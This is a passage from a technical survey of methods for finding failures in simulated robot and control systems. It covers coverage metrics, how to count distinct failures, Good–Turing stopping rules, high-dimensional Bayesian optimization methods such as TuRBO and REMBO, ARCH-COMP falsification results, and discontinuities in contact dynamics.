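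Coverage needs a formula. Corso and colleagues describe a version that lays a grid of *n* points with spacing δ over the scenario space and takes the distance *d*ⱼ from each grid point to the nearest scenario already run:

$$C = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}$$

*C* is 1 if every grid point has a rollout on it and 0 if no rollout lies within δ of any grid point. *C* works best with two or three factors. With six factors and ten grid values for each, 200 rollouts can occupy at most 0.02% of the million grid points.

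### Rankings that change with the measure

In Moss and colleagues' Squares test, failure sampling alone found the most failures but had coverage of only 0.07. Exploration alone found the fewest failures but had the highest coverage, 0.23. The ranking of methods can also reverse when distinct failures are counted instead of all failures.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, searched for failures of automated driving systems with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps recombining and altering the most dangerous scenarios so far. One version ran every scenario in a detailed simulator. Another used a surrogate and skipped the simulator wherever the prediction was clearly a pass or a failure. Both had the same time budget, and the detailed simulator confirmed every failure that counted. The failure counts are averages over six searches, and a cluster is a group of similar failures:

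| Driving test | Failures, simulator only | Failures, with surrogate | Clusters reached, simulator only | Clusters reached, with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 76 | 164 | 60% | 11% |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 37 | 77% | 55% |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 83% | 17% |

In the first two tests, the search with the surrogate found more than twice as many failures but fewer kinds of failure. Sorokin and colleagues also report entropy, which measures how evenly the failures spread over the clusters. In the braking test, the surrogate search had the higher entropy, 91 against 80. A search can have high entropy and still miss clusters if it divides its failures evenly among the few it reaches.

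### What random sampling achieves

Suppose a share *p* of random rollouts fail. Then *N* rollouts find *Np* failures on average, the first failure takes 1/*p* rollouts on average, and the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^*N*. A guided search can at best fail in every rollout. That gives *N* failures, so guidance can raise the count by at most a factor of 1/*p*. For 100 rollouts:

| *p* | Average failures | Average rollouts to first failure | Chance of no failure | Largest possible gain |
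|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 37% | 100-fold |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.003% | 10-fold |
| 50% | 50 | 2 | almost 0 | 2-fold |

A search can find many more failures than random rollouts only if the policy rarely fails. One policy that Kanwal and colleagues tested failed in 95% of random rollouts, so a search could have found at most about 5% more failures.

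The value of *p* also depends on how the random baseline draws its scenarios. In Moss and colleagues' Representative problem, 34% of scenarios drawn evenly from the whole space fail, but failures are extremely rare under the distribution in use. Bayesian Safety Validation reached a failure rate of 59%, which is only 1.7 times the rate of even sampling but far higher than the rate under the distribution in use. In the runway detector comparison, the random baseline draws from the distribution in use.

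The number of rollouts to first failure is a noisy measure. For random search at *p* = 1%, its standard deviation is about 100, as large as its mean, so an average over ten searches still has a standard error of about 31. A limited budget can also bias the average: if each search stops after 100 rollouts and the tester averages only over searches that found a failure, the result is 42 rollouts instead of 100. The tester therefore needs to report the share of searches that succeeded alongside the average. The measure may not depend on the surrogate at all. If *p* = 10% and a search begins with 20 random scenarios, there is an 88% chance that at least one fails before the surrogate chooses any.

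### When two failures count as different

Software testers faced this problem earlier in fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. Many inputs can trigger the same bug, so one fuzzer can produce more crashes than another and still find fewer bugs, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) points out. Testers often merge crashes that have the same stack trace, the chain of function calls active when the program crashed. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), matching only the function names tends to group dissimilar crashes, and a finer match also compares line numbers. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers of device firmware, describes cases where one bug counts as two because the program reached it through different calls, and cases where separate bugs merge into one.

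Surrogates have done poorly on this stricter count. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) tested fuzzers that use a neural network to choose new inputs. These fuzzers found fewer bugs than standard ones when crashes were merged by stack trace. On one image encoder, the standard fuzzer AFL++ found 264 bugs, one neural fuzzer found 170, and another found none.

A robot rollout has no stack trace, so the simplest way to spot duplicate failures is to measure the distance between scenarios. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a typical duplicate, in which two failing scenes differ only by a slight turn of a piece of luggage. But distant scenarios can also share a failure. For example, a robot arm may hit a vase at either end of a table with the same swing of its elbow. A small change can also produce a different failure.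 If the vase moves by 2 mm, the arm may clear it and drop the cup it is holding.

Comparing the trajectories of failed runs gives a better idea of what went wrong. Sorokin and colleagues describe each failed drive by features such as the smallest distance to another road user, the speed at that moment and the hardest braking. *Dynasto* (2026) first removes near-duplicates, using a distance threshold calibrated on about 100 hand-sorted scenarios. It then turns each drive into a sequence of events, such as braking and accelerating, and groups similar sequences. These steps help avoid counting two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets as different failures.

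A tester can also sort failures into types, such as "hit the vase" and "dropped the cup". The counts are easy to understand, but one type can have several causes, and a list written in advance has no entry for a failure nobody expected.

The strictest definition distinguishes failures by root cause. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. To check this, the tester repairs one failure and reruns the others. Those that disappear probably had the same cause. This test is less clear-cut for a neural network than for ordinary software, because the usual repair is more training, which can change the policy's behaviour in unrelated scenarios.

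Failures caused by the simulator should not count. *WM-Cov* (2026), which covers driving tests inside learned simulators, separates these from valid failures and from duplicates. A collision with a road user who plausibly fails to give way is valid, but an emergency stop at a gap in the generated map is not. The method also checks whether the simulator produced the requested scenario. If the tester asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and got daytime traffic without pedestrians, the run does not count towards rainy crossings. If outcomes vary between rollouts with identical settings, the tester also needs to check that a failure recurs.

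### Quality-diversity archives

A quality-diversity search has a built-in definition of when two failures are different. The tester picks a few measures, which are numbers that describe a scenario or its rollout, and divides the range of each into intervals. Every combination of intervals is a cell in an archive, and each cell keeps only the worst scenario found for it so far. The number of distinct failures is the number of cells that contain a failure, so near-identical failures usually count once because they fall into the same cell.

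*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) applies this to people working with robots. In one test, a simulated person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of several objects, and the robot has to infer which one. The measures were the noise in the person's inputs and the average distance between the objects. The robot never ran out of time when the objects were far enough apart, however noisy the inputs, but some arrangements of close objects caused a time-out even when the inputs had almost no noise. Uniform sampling filled much less of the archive and would have shown less of this pattern.

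The search also needs a rule for when to leave a cell. The simplest rule scores a new scenario by how much worse it is than the one already in its cell. Let a higher *f* mean a worse result. If the cell already holds a scenario with *f* = 99, a new one with *f* = 100 scores only 1, and the search moves away from a dangerous region almost as soon as it finds it. An algorithm called CMA-MAE instead scores each scenario by how far *f* exceeds a threshold *t* that rises gradually:

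$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha f$$

With α = 0.5 and *t* starting at 0, five scenarios in a row with *f* = 100 score 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. The search therefore stays in the region for a while before moving on. The rule also helps when all failures have the same *f*, as time-outs do, because cells with fewer visits have lower thresholds and new scenarios score higher there.

To save simulator time, the method first fills a provisional archive with scenarios, using a neural-network surrogate to predict their outcomes. It then runs a sample of these scenarios in the simulator, retrains the surrogate on the results and repeats the process. The predictions are poor at first, but the sample is good training data because it is varied.

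An archive can distinguish failures only by the measures that define its cells. In a test where a person and a robot share a workspace, one measure was the highest probability that the robot assigned to a wrong goal. This measure distinguishes failures in which the robot misjudged the person's goal from failures in which it judged correctly but had to replan because its joints reached their limits. Adding measures quickly makes the archive too large to fill. With ten intervals per measure, two measures give 100 cells and six give a million.

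### How the threshold changes the count

Suppose a tester varies only the vase's position along the table and gives two searches the same budget. A greedy search finds 120 failures, one every 2 mm from 0 to 118 mm and again from 800 to 918 mm. A broad search finds 70 failures in nine groups, which start at 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 800 mm. Each group has seven or eight failures, 2 mm apart. The tester links any two failures that are no further apart than a threshold and counts each linked chain as one cluster:

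| Threshold | Greedy search | Broad search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 120 clusters | 70 clusters |
| 10 mm | 2 clusters | 9 clusters |
| 100 mm | 2 clusters | 1 cluster |
| 700 mm | 1 cluster | 1 cluster |

The broad search wins at a threshold of 10 mm, and the greedy search wins at 1 mm and 100 mm, so a tester who chose the threshold after seeing the results could make either search win. Setting the threshold beforehand on hand-sorted examples, as in *Dynasto*, prevents this. Reporting the counts for several thresholds shows how much the comparison depends on the threshold.

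Clustering each search's failures separately can also split one failure region into several groups. The greedy search's results suggest that the policy fails everywhere from 0 to 118 mm, so the broad search's groups at 0 and 100 mm probably belong to the same region. Pooling the failures of both searches and clustering them with the 10 mm threshold gives eight clusters, of which the greedy search reaches two and the broad search reaches all eight.

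Sorokin and colleagues pool the failures of all their methods in this way, so their coverage figures are shares of the clusters that at least one method found. Kinds of failure that every method missed don't affect these figures. They cluster with HDBSCAN, which replaces the fixed distance threshold with a minimum cluster size, set to three or six failures depending on the system. HDBSCAN treats failures outside such groups as noise, so a kind of failure that turned up only once or twice isn't counted.

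### Estimating what remains unseen

The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next rollout will reveal a new kind of failure. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once in *n* random rollouts, then

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

This is because, if the *n* rollouts are in random order, the last one shows a new kind only if that kind occurred once among the *n*. The chance of that is *f*₁/*n*, and the next rollout should be about as likely to show a new kind.

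Suppose 200 random rollouts produce 14 failures. The arm hits the vase eight times and drops the cup three times, and three other kinds of failure occur once each. The Good–Turing estimate is then 3/200, or 1.5%. It depends heavily on how the tester defines a kind of failure. If the tester counts every failure as different, all 14 occur once and the estimate rises to 7%, the overall failure rate. If the tester merges them all into "task failed", it drops to 0. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the estimate to the conditions a model will encounter in deployment, calls defining these categories a key step. HDBSCAN's clusters are unsuitable because a minimum size of three removes the single occurrences that the estimate is based on. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate can vary widely when the sample is small.

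Böhme's *STADS* (2018) used the estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing. In a test on an image library, each kind was a distinct path through the program. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred once, which gives a chance of about 1 in 142,000 that the next input takes a new path. After a day it was 1 in 1.3 million. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds from the number seen so far, *S*, and the number seen exactly twice, *f*₂:

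$$\hat S = S+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The estimate was about 6,370 paths after 12 hours and fell to about 5,200 after a day. Within a week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, already more than the one-day estimate.

A tester who checks the Good–Turing estimate after every rollout and stops as soon as it looks low will sometimes stop on a lucky dip. Li and colleagues give an upper bound that holds at all checks together with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. It works like a gambler's bet that the chance of a new failure has fallen below some value *u*. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, after each rollout, multiplies it by

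$$1+\lambda(u-Z)$$

*Z* is 1 if the rollout revealed a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. As long as the true chance of a new kind of failure is at least *u*, the capital doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. With *u* = 5% and λ = 1, every rollout without a new failure multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 such rollouts in a row take it past 20. A single new failure cuts the capital by 95%. Since new failures are common early in testing, Li and colleagues average over many bet sizes and starting times.

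In a test on recorded sessions of AI coding agents, sorted into 538 categories of failure, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new failure was below 10%, partly because the true chance fell only slowly from about 15%. A robot arm would need weeks for that many rollouts. The bound also treats all failures alike, so the remaining 10% could include a rare failure that injures someone.

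Good–Turing assumes random rollouts from *p*(*x*), the distribution of scenarios in use. For a guided search, Li and colleagues correct each new failure with an importance-sampling weight, which must stay below a fixed limit. One way to ensure this is to draw each scenario from *p* with probability 1/5 and otherwise use the acquisition function to choose it, so the weight never exceeds 5. Scenarios chosen by the acquisition function then have little or no weight in the estimate, but any failures they reveal are still added to the list of known kinds of failure.

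### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparisons should give each method the same wall-clock time, including the time to train and fit any models. Sorokin and colleagues' method learns whether to run each scenario in a fast simulator or a detailed one. In the braking test it took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, but collecting its training data took another 7.4 hours. Including that time raises the figure to 62 seconds if it is spread over six searches. For a single three-hour search, the figure would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds for plain search in the detailed simulator.

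Parallel simulators favour random sampling. Suppose a rollout takes one minute and the tester has 50 simulators for an hour. Random sampling completes 3,000 rollouts and finds 30 failures on average if *p* = 1%. A search that waits for each result before choosing the next scenario completes at most 60 rollouts. Even if all 60 failed, it would find only twice as many failures as random sampling, despite a failure rate 100 times higher. It can run 50 scenarios at once, but it must then choose each one without knowing the results of the other 49. With a single robot arm, neither method can run rollouts in parallel.

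Each method also needs several runs with different random seeds. In the braking test, plain simulator search found between 32 and 150 failures per run and surrogate search found between 124 and 198, so comparing one run of each could have reversed the ranking. Sorokin and colleagues ran each method six times and compared their own method with the others using a rank-sum test, which compares the order of the results and does not assume a normal distribution.

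Finally, a guided search should beat both evenly spread scenarios and independent random ones. A Latin hypercube design divides each factor's range into as many intervals as there are rollouts and puts one scenario in each interval. Suppose there is one factor and the policy fails in a single stretch covering 1% of its range. Then 100 random rollouts miss the stretch 37% of the time, a Latin hypercube misses it about 17% of the time, and equally spaced scenarios always hit it. The average number of failures is the same for all three, because none of them uses earlier results. In Moss and colleagues' Squares and Mixture problems, uniform sampling and three evenly spread designs all had failure rates between 4% and 6%, compared with 46% to 48% for Bayesian Safety Validation. Evenly spread designs are therefore a stronger baseline for coverage and for the share of successful searches, but not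 for the failure count. Latin hypercubes lose much of their advantage when a failure depends on many factors at once, because they spread scenarios evenly only along each factor separately.

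## Benchmark comparisons on control systems with many parameters

Most published comparisons of failure searches use simulated control systems, such as a car's automatic transmission. The tester varies input signals, for example throttle position over 30 seconds, by dividing the time into segments and giving each segment its own value. Each value is one parameter, so two inputs with 20 segments each make 40 parameters, far more than the three factors that Liao and colleagues varied on a real robot.

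### Why Gaussian processes weaken as parameters multiply

A GP relies on nearby rollouts, but every extra parameter is another way for two scenarios to differ, so distances grow. If each parameter's range has length 1, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between two random scenarios with *d* parameters is √(*d*/6). With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, this has the following effects:

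| Parameters | Typical distance | Correlation between margins at that distance | Share of the space within 5% of an edge | Corners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 51% | 19% | 4 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 3.6% | 65% | 1,024 |
| 40 | 2.58 | 0.0002% | 99% | 1.1 trillion |

With 40 parameters, a rollout provides almost no information about most other scenarios. Rollouts also cover very little of the parameter space. Splitting each parameter's range in half gives 1.1 trillion combinations, and 1,000 rollouts can visit only about one in a billion of them.

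The surrogate's uncertainty is highest at the edges of the search space. A corner is typically twice as far from a random scenario as the centre is, so the standard deviation there stays close to its prior value. Acquisition functions that reward uncertainty therefore repeatedly place rollouts at the edges. Ramezani and colleagues describe this drift and put the practical limit of GP-UCB, one such method, at about ten parameters.

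The default length scale may be part of the problem. To keep the correlation in the table at 51%, the length scale would have to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, from 0.5 for two parameters to 2.2 for 40. Fitting the length scale to the data does not always correct a bad starting value. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that if the starting value is too short, all correlations are close to zero, and a small change in the length scale hardly affects how well the model fits. The gradient then vanishes, and the length scale stays at its starting value. A prior that favours long length scales avoids this.

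*Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) attributes the failures of plain Bayesian optimization (BO) entirely to assuming too complicated a function. With a simpler assumption, plain BO outperformed specialized methods on many real-world problems and worked with thousands of parameters. *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also got strong results just by choosing a better starting value. But these were ordinary optimization problems, and in falsification a long length scale can make the surrogate overconfident, as in the vase example. Ramezani and colleagues did not test this fix, so their results for plain BO may understate what a well-tuned GP can do.

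### Random embeddings

REMBO, short for random embedding Bayesian optimization, searches a space with fewer variables. It assumes that the margin depends on only a few directions in the full space. With 40 parameters and four search variables, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random matrix *A* with 40 rows and four columns.
2. Use a GP on the four search variables to choose the next point *z*.
3. Compute the 40 parameters as *x* = *Az*, and move any value outside its allowed range to the nearest limit.
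4. Run the system with *x* and add the margin to the data for *z*.

The third step creates a new edge problem. If every parameter runs from −1 to 1 and the entries of *A* come from a standard normal distribution, about 25 of the 40 parameters fall outside their range at *z* = (1, 1, 1, 1) and are set to a limit. Two later methods, HeSBO and ALEBO, try to improve on this. HeSBO uses hashing to assign each parameter to one search variable, and ALEBO changes both the kernel and the way it draws the matrix. In all three methods, the tester still has to choose the number of search variables, and a poor choice can leave the search unable to reach any failure.

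Deshmukh, Horvat and colleagues applied REMBO to falsification in 2017. According to Ramezani and colleagues, Deshmukh's group found it comparable to other optimizers such as CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly shifts and reshapes its sampling distribution, but used a different embedding for each system and gave no clear rule for choosing one. A generative model can also reduce the number of search variables, but it learns those variables from data.

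### Trust regions

TuRBO, short for trust region Bayesian optimization, keeps all the parameters but searches only a small box at a time:

1. Place a box around the scenario with the lowest margin so far.
2. Fit a GP inside the box and use an acquisition function to choose the next scenario there.
3. Double the box's sides after a run of improvements, and halve them after a run of rollouts without improvement.
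4. If the box shrinks below a minimum size, discard it and start again with a new one.

Scenarios are closer together in the smaller box. If its sides are 0.2 long, two random scenarios with 40 parameters are typically 0.52 apart, slightly closer than two in the whole two-parameter space. A GP can therefore learn from a moderate number of rollouts. But the box covers only about 10⁻²⁸ of the full space, so the search depends on the margin sloping down towards a failure.

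### User priors

πBO lets the tester state where failures are likely. It multiplies the acquisition function by a prior π(*x*), whose influence fades in the same way as that of *p*(*x*) in Bayesian Safety Validation:

$$x_{\text{next}}=\arg\max_x\ \mathrm{acq}(x)\,\pi(x)^{\beta/j}$$

Here acq(*x*) is the acquisition function, *j* is the step number, and β is the strength of the tester's belief. Suppose β = 10 and the prior makes one scenario ten times as likely to fail as another. The prior then multiplies the first scenario's score, relative to the second's, by 10^(10/*j*), which is 10 at step 10, 1.26 at step 100 and 1.02 at step 1,000. A wrong prior therefore delays the search but does not prevent it from converging.

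A prior can influence the search for many steps when there are many parameters. Ramezani and colleagues used a U-shaped prior that gave the four quarters of each parameter's range weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, because earlier experiments had found many failures at the edges. If the preferences for separate parameters multiply, a scenario with all 40 parameters in an outer quarter has a prior 4⁴⁰ times as high as one with all of them in an inner quarter. With β = 10, the prior still favours the outer scenario by a factor of 256 at step 100, compared with a factor of only 4 for ten parameters.

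### What Ramezani and colleagues found

Ramezani and colleagues compared these methods on ten simulated systems: two versions of an automatic transmission, a line of five cars following one another, a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, an engine's fuel control, a steam condenser, a wind turbine, a signal modulator and an artificial switched system. The number of parameters ranged from 2 to 126. They ran each search 20 times, with up to 1,000 simulations per run.

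TuRBO was run with several acquisition functions: Thompson sampling, the lower confidence bound, and the probability of improvement with targets of 0 and −1. It was compared with πBO, plain BO and two methods that don't use a surrogate. One of these, line search, draws random lines through the space and looks for low margins along them. The other alternates between corners of the space and random points.

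The systems, requirements and input formats gave 62 test problems. Nearly every run of every method solved 35 of them, and no method solved three. On 13 others, the corner-and-random method succeeded in every run. The remaining 11 were the hard problems, with these average success rates:

| Method | All 11 problems | Four problems with 40 parameters | Seven problems with 3 to 10 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
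| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79.5% | 98.8% | 68.6% |
| Line search | 64.5% | 77.5% | 57.1% |
| πBO | 40.5% | 1.3% | 62.9% |
| Plain BO | 15.9% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Corners and random points | 8.6% | 0% | 13.6% |

The paper's text gives 38.2% for πBO, but its individual results average 40.5%. The other three versions of TuRBO averaged between 69% and 76%.

TuRBO clearly beats plain BO here, but its lead over line search is less certain. On three of the four problems with 40 parameters, line search succeeded in every run and needed 75 to 127 simulations on average, compared with 225 to 300 for TuRBO with the lower confidence bound. TuRBO's whole lead at 40 parameters comes from the fourth problem, which concerns the gap between the last two of the five cars. TuRBO solved it in 95% of runs and line search in 10%. TuRBO's success rate on this problem also depended on the acquisition function,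 falling to 60% with a target of −1, 45% with Thompson sampling and 0% with a target of 0.

Six of the 11 hard problems involve an automatic transmission, so each method's average partly reflects how well it handles transmissions. A success rate near 50% over 20 runs has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### When failures sit at corners

Plain BO's drift to the edges helps when the failures are there. The next table gives success rates on four of the 13 problems that corners and random points solved in every run, with the average number of simulations in brackets:

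| Problem | Parameters | Corners and random points | Plain BO | πBO | TuRBO, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched system | 2 | 100% (3) | 100% (18) | 100% (18) | 85–95% |
| Engine speed in fourth gear | 10 | 100% (5) | 100% (47) | 100% (83) | 20–35% |
| Levitating magnet | 12 | 100% (83) | 100% (283) | 35% (232) | 10–25% |
| Gap between the last two cars | 40 | 100% (1) | 100% (6) | 100% (30) | 75–100% |

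TuRBO does poorly on some of these problems because its box stays around the best scenario found so far and rarely reaches a corner. On a version of the magnet problem with only three parameters, the failures lie in a small region near the boundary. Line search found a failure in 45% of runs, plain BO in 35% and TuRBO in 5% to 15%.

The corner-and-random method also used fewer simulations than plain BO on 9 of the 13 problems. A tester with a fast simulator could therefore try some corners first and start a local search only if none of them causes a failure.

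### More parameters do not always make a problem harder

One requirement forbids the car to reach a speed of 120 within 20 seconds. With eight parameters, every run of every method found a failure, in 5 to 86 simulations on average. No run found one with 40 parameters, presumably because the car has to keep accelerating, which requires many separate throttle values to be high at the same time.

Another requirement, that the transmission stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it, became easier to violate with more parameters. With eight parameters, plain BO found a failure in 65% of runs and needed 322 simulations on average when it succeeded. With 40 parameters, it needed one simulation. A throttle that can jump more often probably makes the transmission shift more often. All four wind turbine requirements have 126 parameters, yet every method violated three of them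 within three simulations on average. The fourth took between 30 and 125 simulations, depending on the method.

### BEACON

*BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) also searches one box at a time, but sets the box's size with a rule borrowed from CMA-ES. It computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter across the five worst of 20 simulations, and the next box extends one standard deviation on either side of the mean. A GP with the lower confidence bound chooses 20 scenarios inside that box, and the process repeats. If the lowest margin does not improve in two boxes, the search moves to an unexplored region.

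They compared this with plain BO on five systems with 4 to 11 parameters, using budgets of 100 to 500 simulations and 150 tests per budget. Their measure was the share of simulations that failed, averaged here over the five budgets:

| System | Parameters | BEACON | Plain BO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 4 | 77.5% | 73.6% |
| Automatic transmission | 4 | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Levitating magnet | 8 | 85.9% | 77.5% |
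| F-16 | 5 | 86.1% | 79.3% |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | 15.4% | 15.2% |

BEACON's advantage was largest with small budgets. With 100 simulations of the transmission, 75% failed under BEACON and 53% under plain BO, but with 500 simulations plain BO had the higher failure rate, at 86% compared with 75% for BEACON.

The comparison has no random baseline, which matters most for the fuel control system. Both methods had failure rates close to 15% there at every budget, and CMA-ES reached only 17% with more than 14,000 simulations. Random sampling might have done about as well. The high failure rates on the other systems may include many near-duplicates, because each new box closes in on the worst scenarios already found. Yancosek and Baheri did not count distinct failures. They name large numbers of parameters and discontinuous margins as limitations.

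### The ARCH-COMP competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that test or verify control systems. In its falsification category, each team runs its own tool ten times per requirement, with a limit of 1,500 simulations, and submits the inputs that caused failures. The organizers then rerun many of these inputs to check them. They have not named a winner, because the tools differ in how they encode signals, which requirements they support and how much tuning they need.

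*ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait et al., 2025) reports results for two tools based on GPs. ConBO-LS fits a surrogate to several requirements at once. Part-X, the partitioning method from the theory section, fits a separate GP to each region. FReaK instead uses simulations to learn an approximate model of how the system moves. It calculates which states the model can reach, finds the trajectory with the lowest margin and tests it in the real simulator. If the simulated run meets the requirement, FReaK refits its model and tries again.

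The table shows the number of successful searches out of ten, with the average number of simulations in the successful ones:

| Requirement | Random sampling | ConBO-LS | Part-X | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (35) | 10 (5) |
| First gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 1 (923) | 0 | 0 | 10 (9) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 3 (932) | 6 (1,008) | 3 (863) | 10 (2) |
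| Speed stays below 50 for 8 s at low engine speed | 10 (251) | 9 (545) | 10 (212) | 10 (6) |
| Last two cars regularly keep a gap of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (177) |
| All four gaps between cars stay above 7.5 | 7 (338) | 10 (232) | 9 (682) | 10 (111) |

FReaK needed the fewest simulations on most requirements. It also found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement in all ten searches, using 45 simulations on average, while every method that Ramezani and colleagues tried had failed to find one. With its local GP models, Part-X quickly found the speed failure that random sampling missed, but neither GP tool was clearly better than random sampling on all six requirements.

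The rules put ConBO-LS at a disadvantage, because it shares one budget of 1,500 simulations among all of a system's requirements. It also samples 100 points before its surrogate chooses any. On eight requirements with this signal format, it averaged fewer than 100 simulations, so the surrogate usually played no part in finding the failure. The comparison is fairer on a pacemaker model with a single requirement, where ConBO-LS succeeded in all ten searches with an average of 201 simulations, and random sampling succeeded in eight with an average of 572.

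For the requirement on all four gaps between cars, Part-X found failures in nine of ten searches, yet its 95% confidence interval for the share of failing inputs was zero to zero. It gave the same interval for the requirement on the gap between the last two cars, where it found no failures but FReaK found one in every search. A Part-X estimate of zero is therefore not good evidence that a system is safe.

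FReaK did not take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight tools, two of them new. One of these, CRLFal, trains a reinforcement learning agent that chooses the input as the simulation runs and is rewarded at each step for moving towards a violation. With a budget of only 100 simulations, it found violations of all ten transmission requirements in every search, using 13 to 53 simulations on average. The other, GLLMPro, asks the language model GPT-5 for inputs. Its first simulation exceeded the speed limit of 120 in all ten searches, whereas ConBO-LS found a violation in five and random sampling in none.

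The strongest tool of 2025 therefore used a surrogate other than a GP, and the two strong newcomers of 2026 used no surrogate. FReaK and CRLFal learn from what happens during a simulation. A 33-second transmission run records about 3,300 time points, which a GP fitted to the safety margin reduces to a single number. This may explain part of the gap, but no one has tested it by changing only the information each tool receives.

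*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists FReaK, ARIsTEO and FlexiFal as the competition's surrogate-based tools and ConBO-LS separately under Bayesian optimization. ARIsTEO approximates the system's dynamics with a simple equation, and FlexiFal predicts the margin with a decision tree. In 2026, FlexiFal found a violation of a fuel control requirement in all ten searches, averaging 170 simulations, while random sampling and ConBO-LS never found one.

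The competition also shows that a method can look essential or unnecessary depending on how a signal is encoded. Three of Ramezani and colleagues' hard problems with 40 parameters use the same formulas as three competition requirements. In their experiment, the corner-and-random method never solved any of them, despite trying about 10,000 random inputs for each. In the competition, plain random sampling solved all three in every search, with averages of 157, 472 and 327 simulations. The competition's signals may jump at most once every five seconds, so the 30 seconds that the requirement covers need only about 12 values for the two inputs. This difference in the number of parameters most likely explains the gap.

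### From input signals to robot scenes

These results apply most directly to robot tests in which something changes over time, such as a series of pushes on a walking robot or a person's path through a robot's workspace. The tester can encode such a disturbance in segments, like a throttle signal. The problem of growing distances also applies to any scenario with dozens of numerical parameters.

Most tests of a camera-guided robot arm vary the scene rather than a signal such as throttle over time. The parameters of a throttle signal are all the same quantity at different times, and full throttle throughout, which is a corner of that space, is an ordinary input. A corner of a scene space might combine the dimmest light, the most slippery cup and the most distant target, which may be physically impossible or too unlikely to matter. These benchmarks give no evidence that a robot policy's failures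 cluster in such corners. Factors such as the type of object also have no natural order, so a trust region needs another way to measure distance.

The control benchmarks also provide a numerical margin, whereas *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that tests of automated driving typically start from high-level scenario descriptions and return only pass or fail. Flat margins, which stay the same across many scenarios, already caused trouble in one transmission requirement about the order of gears. A few of the benchmark controllers are neural networks, but none of them uses camera images. Most comparisons also stop at the first failure, so they do not measure how many different failures a method can find.

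The F-16 problem comes closest to a robot scenario because it varies only the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. Plain BO found a crash in 25% of Ramezani and colleagues' runs, line search in 65%, and the four versions of TuRBO in 70% to 85%. Local models can therefore help even with three parameters when the failures occupy a small part of the space.

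## Discontinuous safety margins in contact and manipulation

A Gaussian process (GP) predicts well when neighbouring scenarios have similar margins, but they often don't when a robot handles objects. Suppose a two-fingered gripper squeezes a cup weighing 4 N (about 400 g) with 5 N from each finger. Friction can carry at most 2 × 5 × μ newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction, so the gripper can hold the cup only if μ is at least 0.40. The robot lifts the cup when μ is 0.41 and drops it when μ is 0.39.

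### Why a tiny change can flip the outcome

Hard objects barely deform when they collide, so their velocities change almost instantly. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, describe a block that lands on one corner. The block tips one way or the other depending on whether its centre of mass is slightly to the left or right of that corner, so two nearly identical starts end very differently. Grasping has a similar threshold, because fingers that close 1 mm short of a handle touch nothing.

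Friction adds another threshold, because it is usually weaker once an object starts to slide. *Hybrid-time PINNs* (2026) simulates a robot that uses a spring to pull a steel pin out of a tight hole. The hole presses on the pin with 40 N. The friction coefficient is 0.45 at rest and 0.30 during sliding, so friction can resist up to 18 N before the pin moves but only 12 N while it slides. The pin repeatedly sticks and slips until the fourth slip carries it out of the hole. With slightly more friction, it might still be stuck after the fourth slip. Friction also drops when a cup starts to slip from a gripper, so the cup tends to keep slipping until it falls.

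The policy can amplify a small physical difference. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a black bowl and then moved its empty gripper towards the plate as if it held the bowl. Other policies are designed to change their behaviour on contact. The policy in *FA-RDP* (2026) generates actions at a low frequency during the approach and switches to a high frequency once the contact force becomes informative. If a slightly different scenario delays or prevents such a switch, the rest of the rollout can change completely.

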